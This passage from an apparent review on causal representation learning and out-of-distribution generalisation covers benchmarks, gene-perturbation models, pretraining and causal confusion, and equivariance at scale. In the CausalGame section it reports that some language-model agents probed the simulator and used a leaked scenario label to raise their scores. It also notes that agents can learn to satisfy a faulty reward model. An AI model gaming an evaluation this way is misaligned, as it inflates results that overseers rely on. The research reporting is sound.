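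### A light tunnel with known causes

Most tests of these methods use synthetic data that satisfy the method's own assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge instead built a physical test, a tunnel with a coloured lamp at one end, two rotating polarising filters, light sensors and a camera. The hidden causes are the five settings that the experimenters control: the red, green and blue brightness and the two filter angles. The mixing function is real, but the relations among the settings are artificial because the experimenters draw the values from a causal model of their choice.

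They tested one method from each of three families. The first method compares environments with different interventions, and they gave it 10,000 images from each of six environments. A common score for recovery is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which matches each learned coordinate to a true variable and averages the absolute correlations. The method scored 0.89 on images from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel but only 0.29 on the real ones. Its theory assumes that the same settings always produce the same image, but the real lamp flickers and the sensors add noise.

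The second method looks for what several views share. It recovered the lamp's colours from the images and the light sensors, even though different colours can give similar sensor readings, which violates the theorem's assumptions. It failed to recover the filter angles, although one of the views was an almost exact reading of the angle. A network with the same architecture learned the angles from the images when trained with labels, so the images did contain the information. The third method uses a sequence of images and a record of which variable the experimenters changed at each step. It failed about equally on real and simulated images, with an average $R^2$ between each variable and its intended coordinate of 0.09 and 0.12 respectively.

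Noise explains the first failure fairly well. The theorems assume unlimited samples and perfect training, so the other two failures could come from the optimisation, the architecture or the amount of data. Gamella and colleagues tried a wide range of settings and consulted the developers of two of the methods, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

High scores can also be misleading. The completely mixed, rotated pair from the earlier example has an MCC of 0.71. If size and brightness had a correlation of 0.9, a network that output size twice and ignored brightness would score 0.95. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) finds that each of the usual measures of recovery fails in at least one common type of evaluation.

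### Predicting the effect of changing two genes

Biology offers large numbers of real interventions. In the dataset that Jiang and colleagues use, experimenters altered the activity of chosen genes and then measured gene expression in individual cells. Models learn from single-gene changes and must then predict the results of 112 two-gene changes, none of which appears in training. This tests OOD generalisation to new combinations of interventions.

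Jiang and colleagues argue that most gene activity is the same whichever gene the experimenters alter, and that this background obscures the effects of the intervention. Their network has one block of hidden variables for the background and another for the responses, with a causal graph over the response variables. An extra loss term pulls the background representations of altered and unaltered cells together. On synthetic data that follow the theorem's model, this term raised the MCC for the response variables from 0.81 to 0.86 and the $R^2$ for the background block from 0.66 to 0.97.

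The network's root-mean-square error on the double changes was 0.447, compared with 0.489 for the best of three standard regression methods. It also beat four earlier models with hidden causal variables, including the one from *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement*, whose error was about 0.61.

However, a much simpler additive model, which sums the effects of the two single changes, did slightly better on the full set of genes, with an error of 0.442 against the causal network's 0.449. The network did much better on the share of variance explained in individual cells, scoring 0.98 where the additive model scored below zero. Jiang and colleagues suggest that addition works here because few of the gene pairs interact strongly, and that it would fail where they do. Their explanation is plausible, but the dataset can't confirm it.

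*OCCAM* (2026) reports that an ordinary multilayer perceptron, which learns the single-gene responses and then learns to combine them, predicts expression after changes to two genes with lower error than competing models or the sum of the single-gene responses. The interventions in the training data clearly help with this task, but the evidence that recovering the hidden causes helps is much weaker.

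### Choosing an invariance instead of recovering variables

In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) set a more modest goal. Different causal structures call for different kinds of invariance, and a method that enforces the wrong one may discard useful information. They consider three possibilities:

- If the label causes the input, examples with the same label should have the same distribution of representations in every environment.
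- If the input causes the label, the label should have the same distribution given the representation, which is the condition that IRM pursues.
- If a hidden variable affects both the label and part of the input, the representation as a whole should have the same distribution everywhere.

During training, the method measures how badly the representation violates each condition and mainly penalises the smallest violation. The idea is that a network can satisfy the right condition without losing accuracy, but not the wrong ones. The method needs environment labels and doesn't identify any hidden variables.

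The method chose the correct structure in 75 to 95 per cent of runs on five benchmarks that Behnam and Wang built from published causal graphs. On coloured digits with the colour correlation reversed, it reached 45 per cent accuracy, compared with 27 for ERM and 21 for IRM. This is a clear improvement, but it is still below the 50 per cent expected from guessing at random between two classes.

On PACS, accuracy rose from 62.2 per cent with ERM to 64.3, and it rose by about 3 and 4 points on two other image datasets. In these comparisons, Behnam and Wang kept a pretrained image network frozen and chose the penalty's strength using accuracy in the test environment, which a developer would not be able to measure. When they fine-tuned the whole network, with photographs held out, ERM reached 95.1 per cent and their method 95.0. Photographs may leave little room for improvement, because the network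 had been pretrained on similar images. Their statistical test also rejected all three conditions on every split of PACS, so the chosen structure is only the closest fit of the three.

### When the right mechanism is not enough

As the earlier drug example showed, a predictor with the correct causal effect can do badly when a hidden cause has a new distribution. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, consider inputs and labels with a hidden common cause $U$. The best prediction then has two parts:

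$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_u P(u\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,u)$$

The first factor, called abduction, is an inference about the hidden cause. The second, called deduction, is a prediction from the input and that cause. The deduction stays the same if the label's mechanism does, but the abduction changes whenever the distribution of the hidden cause changes.

In the drug example, recovery was $Y:=X-2H+N_Y$, with dose $X$ and severity $H$. Suppose now that severity varies within each hospital, with mean $m$ and variance 1, and that the dose equals severity plus noise of variance 1. The best estimate of severity from the dose is $(X+m)/2$, so the best prediction of recovery is

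$$X-2\cdot\frac{X+m}{2}=-m.$$

The right prediction for every patient is 0 in a hospital with $m=0$ and −3 in one with $m=3$. A network that learned the drug's mechanism perfectly in the first hospital would be wrong by 3 on average in the second, unless it also learned that the patients there are sicker.

Ordinary data determine only the combined prediction, so many pairs of abduction and deduction fit equally well. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's algorithm searches for pairs that agree with the labelled training environments, without trying to find the true pair, and uses each to construct a plausible new environment. An adversary picks the environment where the current classifier does worst. The algorithm then trains the classifier to reduce its worst error over all the environments found so far, and repeats both steps until the worst error stops rising.

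This classifier reached 76 per cent accuracy on the held-out reversed environment of coloured digits, about what a network can achieve from shape alone. ERM, IRM and twelve other methods all scored about 10 per cent. The algorithm's settings were chosen using only the training environments, which usually favours networks that rely on colour, but the adversary had presumably left few of those to choose from. On PACS, the method averaged 84.6 per cent, slightly below ERM's 85.5. On OfficeHome, which has 65 categories of objects in four styles, it averaged 69.3 per cent, compared with 68.7 for the best competitor.

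Jalaldoust and Bareinboim suggest that PACS fits their assumptions less well because drawing style may also affect the deduction. The guarantee also assumes that every representation the algorithm constructs for the new environment corresponds to an input that occurs there, which nobody can test before seeing inputs from that environment.

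## Whether large-scale pretraining already supplies the missing information

Environment labels, interventions and paired observations take effort to collect. In pretraining, the developers of large language models instead train a network to predict text and images gathered from much of the internet, for example by guessing the next word. If this data already contains the missing information, developers have less need for architectural priors or specially collected data.

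In June 2022, David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, and a co-author published a post that argues against this hope. They expect pretrained models to suffer from causal confusion, which means mistakes about which parts of a model's surroundings cause which others. Their argument has five steps.

1. Pretraining is ERM on a fixed dataset, which the model cannot influence.
2. The data come from many environments, and some of the causes that differ between environments are missing from the records.
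3. The relations among the recorded variables therefore differ between environments too. More data, or more varied data, changes the average relation that the model learns but does not make it correct in each environment.
4. Because of the missing causes, no model can predict the data perfectly. Any correlation that helps on average reduces the loss, so the model will use spurious ones.
5. People then use the model to make decisions. Its actions are interventions, which can break the correlations it relies on.

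One of their examples is DALL-E 2, an image generator of the time. Asked for a green stop sign in a field of red flowers, it drew a red sign in eight of ten pictures, possibly because nearly all the stop signs in its training data were red. They present the argument as a serious possibility and say they are most uncertain about whether fine-tuning can correct the spurious correlations a model picks up in pretraining.

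### Shorts, ice cream and sun

The third step rests on an example. On sunny days, 90 per cent of people in shorts buy ice cream, and on other days 25 per cent do. The data record clothes and purchases but not the weather, so the best prediction for someone in shorts is

$$P(\text{ice cream}\mid\text{shorts})=0.9\,P(\text{sun}\mid\text{shorts})+0.25\,P(\text{no sun}\mid\text{shorts})$$

The prediction is 77 per cent for a town where the sun shone in 80 per cent of the shorts cases, and 38 per cent for one where it shone in 20 per cent of them. A model trained on equal numbers of cases from the two towns would predict 57.5 per cent, which is wrong by about 20 points in both, and unlimited data from the same towns would not change this.

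The post's formula weights the two cases by how often the sun shines overall, but it should weight them by the probabilities of sun and no sun given that someone is wearing shorts. Suppose that 40 per cent of days in the first town are sunny, and that people wear shorts on 60 per cent of sunny days and 10 per cent of other days. The sun is then shining in 80 per cent of the cases where someone is wearing shorts, and the correct prediction is 77 per cent, whereas the post's formula gives 51 per cent.

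If the weather is the only common cause, the lower figure of 51 per cent is instead the share of people who would buy ice cream if someone made everybody wear shorts every day. The corrected formula also shows that the prediction can fail even if the climate stays the same. If a fashion led people to wear shorts equally often in all weathers, the correct prediction would fall from 77 to 51 per cent.

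The example contains two kinds of failure, and only one of them is a confusion about causes. Someone who knows that wearing shorts doesn't make people buy ice cream still can't predict sales in a new town without knowing its weather. The other failure is mistaking a correlation for an effect, which matters to anyone who acts on the prediction. If clothes have no effect of their own, about 40 per cent of people in trousers buy ice cream in the first town, compared with 77 per cent of people in shorts. A seller who took this difference for an effect might hand out free shorts, but the share of people buying ice cream would stay at 51 per cent.

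### Clues in the surrounding text

A model may be able to infer the environment without environment labels. The post's conclusion that ERM can never produce a model free of causal confusion without those labels is therefore too strong, even for the prediction problem. Commenters objected that a deep network can discover variables that are not named in its data. A language model processes whole passages, and a passage about shorts may mention the month, the town or a sunburn, which could help the model infer the environment.

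Other people's purchases also help identify the town. Suppose half of all passages come from each of the two towns, and a passage has already described five people in shorts on different days, four of whom bought ice cream. The passage then comes from the sunnier town with probability 0.86, and the best estimate of the probability that the next person in shorts buys ice cream is 72 per cent. After ten people, eight of whom bought ice cream, the estimate is 76 per cent, almost the correct value for that town. ERM on whole passages favours this inference because it lowers the training loss, and the boundaries between passages serve as environment labels by grouping observations from the same town.

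The inference works only for the kinds of town in the training data. In a town where the sun never shines, the correct prediction is 25 per cent, but a model that chooses between the two familiar towns can't predict less than 38 per cent. Passages about people who choose their own clothes also don't show what would happen if a seller handed out shorts.

### Whether better compression finds the true causes

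Another commenter suggested that larger models compress their data better, and that true causal structure gives the best compression, so spurious patterns should disappear as models grow. Counting parameters shows when this could work. Suppose 100 towns differ only in how often the sun shines. A separate table of clothes and purchases for each town needs three probabilities per town, or 300 in all. A causal description needs one frequency of sunshine per town, two probabilities for wearing shorts and four for buying ice cream, or 106. A learner that prefers short descriptions would have a reason to assume a hidden cause that varies between towns, even if the data don't include the weather.

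With only one town, however, the table needs three numbers and the causal description needs seven. Compression therefore favours the hidden cause only if the data cover many environments and distinguish between them. Even then, the shortest description may not be the true one. The forward and reverse models have the same number of parameters for the two Gaussian variables whose causal direction the data did not determine.

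A model that discovered the hidden cause would still keep the correlation, because shorts are useful evidence when a passage doesn't mention the weather, and ignoring them would increase the loss. One commenter expected large models to learn both the causal structure and the correlations, as people do. That seems the most likely outcome if compression works as hoped, but the model might not use the causal structure when choosing an action.

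### Learning from other people's experiments

The strongest objection is that a fixed dataset need not be purely observational. A doctor who reads about a clinical trial learns from an intervention without performing it, and the internet contains many reports of interventions. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues tested whether a network can learn how to run new experiments from records of earlier ones (*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, 2023).

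They reason that an agent can divide its task into two stages. It first changes each variable in turn and observes the results, a fixed routine that is easy to imitate. The results contain the information it needs to work out the causal structure, which it can then use to pursue a goal. In principle, a network can learn both stages by imitation, as long as it can intervene when people use it.

In the first experiment, each episode used a new random causal graph linking five variables, A to E. The agents could set each variable once, and then had to make one chosen variable as large as possible. They were trained only to imitate recordings of an expert that did both stages optimally. In these recordings, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the hardest test, setting D was the best way to increase E, which the agents could discover only from their own experiments. They still earned close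 to the highest possible reward. Their choices matched the optimal ones more closely than they matched any of four simpler rules, two of which used only correlations. Follow-up tests confirmed that observing without intervening was not enough.

In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in each episode. The agents learned to experiment on exactly those five, even when the recordings did not include that set.

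Explanations made a large difference in a second task, where the agents saw images of objects that varied in colour, shape and texture. They earned a reward for picking up an object that was unique in one of these attributes, but the attribute that counted changed between episodes. The agents could alter objects to find out which attribute counted. During training they also had to predict short explanations, for example that an object was correct because it was the only square one. Without having to predict explanations, they learned less readily.

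In a variant, the rewarded object was unique in all three respects, so agents could not tell from the rewards which respect mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those trained on texture explanations chose the one with the unique texture. The explanations gave agents a way to choose between solutions that fitted the rest of the data equally well, which pooled samples could not provide.

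Lampinen and colleagues also gave a written version of the task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three respects counted. The model could solve cases where the third counted only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers had selected the examples for good results on the first two respects, so the result applies to a carefully prompted model.

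The study refutes the assumption that data a model merely reads can contain only correlations. It does not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, or that hidden common causes no longer matter. Its causal graphs were small and had no loops, and its first agents had one input and one action for each variable. The results are consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the theorem concerns data without interventions and the recordings contained many interventions by a competent expert. Internet text is less orderly than these recordings, and nobody has measured how much of it would provide the same kind of causal information.

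### When more varied data help

The claim that variety does not help also needs qualifying. In *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, del Río, Florea and colleagues (2025) compared adding more data with adding more varied data. They trained a transformer on 75,000 computer-generated scenes of cubes, cylinders and spheres, and it had to fill gaps in each scene's description. Cubes and cylinders appeared only in certain colours during training, and the test scenes showed the shape and colour combinations left out.

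With eight colours, the network almost always misidentified the shape in these new combinations, and its accuracy was far below the 33 per cent expected from guessing. It had apparently learned to treat a colour and a shape as one feature. Training on more scenes of the same kind made the result slightly worse. Increasing the number of colours to 216 raised accuracy by up to 89 percentage points, and training on only a quarter of these more colourful scenes still gave much higher accuracy than training on the full eight-colour set.

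The researchers think the network learns to detect shape separately because memorising combinations becomes harder as the number of colours grows. Two other changes also weakened the link, but by less. Randomly shifting the hue of a whole scene, a form of data augmentation, added up to 15 points. Limiting each scene to three colours added about as much, but made the network up to 14 points worse at naming colours.

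These results are consistent with the shorts example. Every scene shows the shape of its objects, so one predictor is correct for all combinations, and variety makes the network more likely to find it. In the shorts example, the inputs omit the weather, so no predictor that uses only clothes is correct in every town. Variety therefore helps with the shifts that DomainBed mostly tests, in which the correct label depends only on what the image shows. It helps with missing causes only insofar as the varied data contains clues to them.

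### Spurious features after pretraining

Images from the internet are far more varied than cubes in 216 colours, yet models trained on them still use shortcuts. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a test for vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. A typical question is about the weather in a sunny scene where someone is holding an umbrella.

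They began with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a spurious feature, and human annotators agreed in 194 cases. For each case, the researchers generated ten images with the feature and ten without it. They kept the case if GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max was at least 30 percentage points less accurate when the feature was present. This left 124 kinds of spurious correlation. The table shows the accuracy (%) of eight of the fifteen models they tested.

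| Model | Original images | Generated images with the spurious feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2 | 34.6 | 80.6 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1 | 42.9 | 78.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion weights | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion weights | 31.5 | 38.1 | 78.2 |
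| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

All fifteen models did worse than guessing on the original images. The selection process started from GPT-4o's errors, which exaggerates this result, especially for GPT-4o. Selection alone doesn't explain why models from other companies also fail on the same questions. Their failures suggest that they share many of GPT-4o's shortcuts. The larger Llama model is better than the smaller one at ordinary questions but not at these.

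The comparison with ordinary questions also mixes the effect of the spurious feature with the general difficulty of the selected questions. The 30-point rule is a fairer check, but each set has only ten images. A model that was right half the time on both sets would show such a gap by chance about 13 per cent of the time, and each case could pass on any of three models.

Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference to two of the three that Yang and colleagues tested. Warning them about spurious features helped more, and raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original images from 16 to 42 per cent. Fine-tuning had the largest effect. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated images for some of the correlations and tested it on others. Its accuracy on original images rose from 35.2 to 78.4 per cent, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2 to 67.2 per cent.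 When they added ordinary questions to the training set, its accuracy was 64.8 per cent on original images and 74.5 per cent on ordinary questions.

This bears directly on the question that Krueger and his co-author thought most uncertain. Fine-tuning can change how a pretrained model responds to spurious features, including ones absent from the fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to pay attention to the whole scene. But the obvious answer was wrong in every generated training image, so the models may simply have learned to avoid it, which would also improve their results on this test but worsen them on ordinary questions.

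### Agents that have to run their own experiments

All fifteen of those models date from 2025 or earlier, and answering questions about pictures does not require them to intervene. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 language models as agents that must discover a hidden mechanism by experiment. The agent designs a drone by dividing protection among seven parts, such as the engine, wing and antenna. It may send out 200 drones in up to ten batches, and then submits a final design, which the game tests on 1,000 drones. A hidden structural causal model determines which drones survive.

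The 14 scenarios contain traps that would mislead a purely statistical analysis. In one, the agent can inspect only the drones that return, and an intact antenna makes a drone easier for the enemy to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that bad weather breaks half of all antennas, and that 80 per cent of drones with a broken antenna return but only 40 per cent of those with an intact one. Keeping every antenna intact would then lower the survival rate from 60 to 40 per cent, even though two thirds of the returning drones have broken antennas and so seem to need stronger ones.

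The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.5, reached a survival rate of 68.0 per cent, while the best possible designs reach 78 to 85 per cent depending on the scenario. Some agents did no better than simple programs without a language model. Each agent also had to explain its design, and only 5 to 7 per cent of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning. Agents often succeeded by trial and error, and some abandoned correct designs. More computation for reasoning did not consistently help. Better software around the model improved survival but not the explanations.

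An agent might act on causal knowledge that it fails to write down, so low marks for its explanation don't prove that it lacked a causal model. But of the qualities Chen and colleagues graded in the reports, only causal reasoning predicted whether success during exploration would carry over to the final test. Some agents also bypassed the task by probing the simulator and identifying the hidden scenario from a leaked label. This raised survival by an average of 18.5 percentage points in the affected trials, until the researchers removed the leak.

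The agents in Lampinen and colleagues' study did much better, but they had been trained to imitate an expert on closely related problems, and nothing distorted the results of their experiments. Language models are trained on many descriptions of survivorship bias, but the drone results suggest that training on descriptions of an error is not enough for a model to avoid it in an unfamiliar setting.

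Some evidence favours scale. In *YoCausal* (2026), a test of video generators, a model's overall rank in causal understanding correlated with its number of weights (0.70) and its release date (0.62). Newer and larger models also tend to have different architectures and training data, so size may not be the only cause of the higher ranks.

### What interaction adds

The first step of the 2022 argument no longer describes how developers train many language models. After pretraining, they often use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Models also use tools, such as search engines and programs that run code. *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* connects this to causal confusion. A model trained on a static dataset learns which things usually occur together, but to act well it needs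 to know the distribution of results given its own interventions.

Interaction can supply the missing information. In the shorts example, a seller who hands out shorts on 100 randomly chosen days and sees about 51 per cent of the recipients buy ice cream can be fairly sure that the 77 per cent in the records does not describe the effect of wearing shorts. The days have to be random, because a seller who hands out shorts only when the sun shines will see 90 per cent of people buy ice cream and become more confident in the mistaken belief that wearing shorts makes people buy it.

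Reinforcement learning does not ensure this kind of randomness, because a model mostly repeats the actions it already prefers. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that agents learn false associations between a cue in the task and a particular tool, and call the tool because the cue is present. The paper proposes a reward that depends partly on whether the tool was necessary.

When people's preferences determine the reward, developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences. *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien et al., 2022) found that such models were highly sensitive to spurious features. Interacting with a faulty reward model would teach an agent to satisfy that model, which may not be what people want.

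Some reinforcement learning involves no new causal information. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, gave Qwen2.5 models a complete description of a causal model with ten variables and asked them to calculate probabilities. Some were probabilities after an observation, like the 77 per cent in the shorts example, some were probabilities after an intervention, like the 51 per cent, and others were counterfactual. A program checked each answer.

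For models with 7 or 32 billion weights, reinforcement learning gave better results on the first two kinds of question than training on the correct answers, and it carried over better to kinds of question absent from training. It also reduced errors such as confusing an intervention with an observation. It did not give better results for the 3-billion-weight model, which stopped working through the steps, or for models trained and tested on counterfactuals. Part of the advantage came from being allowed to reason, since the comparison models had to answer immediately. A 32-billion-weight model that reasoned without extra training beat one trained to answer directly.

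These models became better at using a causal model they were given, which is a different skill from discovering one. Even this improvement needs checking, because *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on synthetic causal problems can raise scores greatly, and that earlier work did not investigate whether the gains came from reasoning or from shortcuts in the problems.

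Interaction is most informative when the model's actions change something and the model sees the result, as when it edits a program and runs it. Such training provides real interventions, but only on systems that developers can safely let a model disturb many times. A model can learn what happens when it deletes a line of code this way, but it still depends on experiments that other people have run and described to learn the effects of a new drug or a change in interest rates.

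## What each approach costs, and how far one can replace the other

An architectural prior and extra training information can both exclude predictors that fit the original training data, the prior because a designer assumes they are wrong and the extra information because it contradicts them. One can replace the other when the designer knows a fact that can be either built into the network or shown in its examples, such as that rotating a molecule does not change its energy. But a designer who doesn't know which of two variables causes the other can do neither, and has to look for evidence.

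### The price of a wrong assumption

In the virus example, the correct prior excludes the instrument's reading $X_2$. Suppose a designer confuses cause and effect and excludes the exposure $X_1$ instead. Least squares then gives $\hat Y=\tfrac{8}{9}X_2$. The table shows the mean squared errors.

| Designer's assumption | Training conditions | $X_2$ replaced by noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 12.32 |
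| Use only $X_1$ (correct) | 4 | 4 |
| Use only $X_2$ (wrong) | 0.89 | 15.11 |

The wrong prior does almost no harm until the instrument breaks. It then does as much harm as shuffling the exposure values did, because the designer has removed the only input that still works. Testing on held-back patients from the same hospital would not reveal the mistake, because the wrong prior would score better there than the correct one. Its error of 0.89 is close to the best possible 0.80.

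Environment labels could reveal it with little data. In the hospital with the worse instrument, the best weight on $X_2$ alone is 0.67 instead of 0.89, and with about 60 patients from each hospital the two estimates would typically be three standard errors apart. If the hospitals' instruments don't differ, the designer is left with the ERM predictor. So uninformative evidence does no harm in this example, while a wrong prior does. This isn't a general rule, since invariant risk minimisation did worse than ERM in one of the coloured-digits tasks.

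More data can't correct a prior that the network is unable to override. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) gives an example from networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms. If each atom receives information only from its nearest neighbours, and only once, no amount of training data will let the network represent more complex interactions accurately.

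### Symmetry built in and symmetry learned

Symmetry allows a fairly direct comparison, because experimenters can keep the task fixed and change only how the network acquires the same knowledge. A network $f$ is equivariant to a set of transformations if, for every transformation $g$ in the set and every input $x$,

$$f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$$

Rotating a molecule should rotate the forces a network predicts on its atoms. Designers can guarantee this by restricting the network's layers. They can also train an ordinary network on randomly rotated copies of the data, or on enough examples to cover every orientation without added rotations. Only the last method replaces the designer's assumption with evidence, because rotated copies still express that assumption.

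Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, simulated scenes in which three to ten rigid objects moved under gravity and collided. Networks received the objects' surfaces at two moments and had to predict them at the next. One network was a standard transformer, and the other was a similar transformer equivariant to shifts, rotations and reflections. With practically unlimited data, the equivariant network had about half the loss of the plain one at every budget from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations. For a budget of $C$ operations, the fitted curves for the lowest achievable loss are

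$$L_{\text{plain}}=\frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}},\qquad L_{\text{equivariant}}=\frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}$$

According to these curves, the plain transformer needs about 12 times as much computation to match an equivariant one trained with $10^{18}$ operations. The curves would meet near $10^{27}$ operations, but the exponents are too uncertain to say whether the gap would ever close.

Brehmer and colleagues also varied the amount of distinct data at a fixed budget. The equivariant network's advantage was much larger when there was little data. Training the plain transformer on transformed copies of the data removed this advantage when the transformer went through the data thousands of times, but made no difference when it saw each example only once.

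For the same nominal number of operations, the equivariant network could take ten times as long to train, partly because its many small operations ran inefficiently. This could cancel most of the twelvefold saving. The "plain" transformer also had built-in assumptions, since Brehmer and colleagues designed both networks to keep objects rigid and to ignore the order of the inputs.

### Whether the advantage survives at scale

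Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) report in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* that the advantage grows with scale. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular structures to predict energies and forces, and found that the loss fell roughly as $C^{-\gamma}$. The last column of the table follows from the exponent $\gamma$.

| Network | Built-in geometry | Exponent $\gamma$ | Fall in loss with ten times the computation |
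|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message-passing network | No rotational symmetry | 0.14 | 28% |
| EGNN | Rotational symmetry, with vectors | 0.17 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Rotational symmetry, with distances and angles | 0.26 | 44% |
| eSEN | Rotational symmetry, with higher-order features | 0.40 | 60% |

The pattern was the same for training time as for operations. Augmentation did not change the plain network's exponent. When the network made 100 passes over 1 per cent of the data, adding rotated copies prevented overfitting and restored the exponent to 0.14, but no higher. Adding a loss term for errors on five rotated copies of each example made training take six times as much computation and also left the exponent unchanged.

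Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers should not leave a network to discover symmetry by itself. But three of the four networks have rotational symmetry built in, and their exponents still range from 0.17 to 0.40, so symmetry alone can't explain most of the variation. The richer geometric features probably matter more. The study also has no plain transformer, because transformers became unstable at larger scales.

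Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, trained a plain transformer with a billion weights on this kind of data. The transformer had no built-in rotational symmetry and no rule about which atoms interact. They compared it with a 6-million-weight eSEN network trained on the same data with the same number of operations. The transformer's accuracy was competitive on molecular compositions absent from training, and it ran faster despite its size because current hardware and software suit transformers.

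When Kreiman and colleagues rotated a molecule, the transformer's predicted forces rotated almost correctly, with an average cosine similarity above 0.99. In the early layers, attention between atoms fell off with distance roughly as $1/r^2$, like an electrostatic force. But the transformer's direct force predictions did not conserve energy in long simulations. They fixed this only by fine-tuning the model to calculate forces from the slope of its predicted energy, and calculating forces this way is itself a physical constraint.

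The two studies are compatible. Kreiman and colleagues compared the transformer with eSEN at a single budget, so their result doesn't show which would improve faster with more computation. Neither study determines whether a well-trained transformer can match eSEN's exponent.

Results on smaller problems also vary. In *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter* (2026), networks estimated the alignment of molecules from images. Augmentation improved the plain networks, but even the best of them had larger errors than the worst network with built-in quarter-turn symmetry. By contrast, *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022) reports that augmentation beat built-in symmetry at smaller scales, although the two scaled in opposite ways.

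### Systems without built-in symmetry

AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, is the best-known system to drop a built-in symmetry. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, note that it abandoned the equivariant architecture of AlphaFold 2 and relied on augmentation. It still uses some specialised knowledge, because, as *Proteina* (2025) points out, it depends on rich representations of a protein's amino acid sequence and of related sequences.

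*Proteina* describes a plain transformer with up to about 400 million weights that generates proteins and learned rotational symmetry approximately. *SimpleFold* (2025) also removes several computationally intensive components that AlphaFold 2 used to process pairs of amino acids. Its largest version, with 3 billion weights, is competitive on standard protein-folding tests. *Zatom-2* (October 2026) still uses a plain transformer, trained on rotated copies of the data, to generate molecules and materials.

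*Zatom-1* (2026), which describes the previous version of that system, directly compares a plain transformer with 80 million weights to an equivariant counterpart with 23 million, which has the 12 rotations of a tetrahedron built in. Both also trained on rotated copies of the data. On QM9, a collection of small molecules, the plain network generated chemically valid molecules 92.88 per cent of the time after 399 passes through the data. The equivariant one reached 95.20 per cent after 249 passes, although each pass took about 3.5 times as much computation. A plain network with 300 million weights, which needs roughly as much computation as the equivariant one, reached 95.19 per cent after training on crystals as well.

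The equivariant network failed to converge when its training data included crystals. The researchers had encoded crystals as lengths, angles and fractions of a repeating cell, which doesn't directly give the ordinary geometry that the equivariant layers need. The plain network learned from both encodings. The researchers think a shared coordinate system would solve the problem, but someone would have to redesign the data to suit the prior.

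For OOD generalisation, it also matters whether a learned symmetry holds beyond the transformations seen in training. A built-in symmetry holds for every input. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) states that augmentation does not guarantee this, and reports that image networks were less equivariant on test data than on training data, especially on OOD inputs.

Santos-Escriche and colleagues tested this by training a small transformer to classify three-dimensional shapes under small transformations of a given kind, then testing it on larger ones. It handled changes of scale well, and it handled rotations nearly as well as PointNet, a network with special modules for aligning shapes. Shifts were the hardest. Transformations that distort angles were harder to learn even within the training range, and accuracy on them remained lower even when many more transformed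 copies were added to the training data. Learned symmetry can extend beyond the training range, but how far depends on the symmetry. Santos-Escriche and colleagues also note that exact symmetry is too restrictive when noise or imperfections make the real symmetry only approximate.

### Sutton's argument and the replies to it

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that, in the long run, general methods with more computation tend to outperform methods that encode researchers' knowledge. As Ngo and Ravanbakhsh summarise it, large enough models can learn structures such as symmetry, so the effort of building them in is eventually wasted. Kreiman and colleagues agree with Sutton, and add that each new problem tends to need a new prior and that a general method may find a solution no designer would have anticipated. For example, their transformer learned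 to attend to more distant atoms when an atom was isolated, whereas many specialised networks use the same cut-off distance for every atom.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh reply that a prior can change how quickly a network improves, in which case more computation widens the gap. Brehmer and colleagues give a possible reason why an equivariant network would have an advantage even with unlimited data. A plain network starts from nearly all functions and must use part of its training to rule out those that break the symmetry, which an equivariant network excludes by design. Goyal and Bengio suspect that matching some priors would take exponentially more data, which may not exist.

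A network can learn from data that rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged, because the same molecule can appear in several orientations. But even if Sutton is right about symmetry, his conclusion does not extend to causal mechanisms that the data leave undetermined, such as the causal direction in the Gaussian models. More computation helps with such mechanisms only if it comes with new evidence, for instance from a model that runs its own experiments.

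### Who pays, and for what

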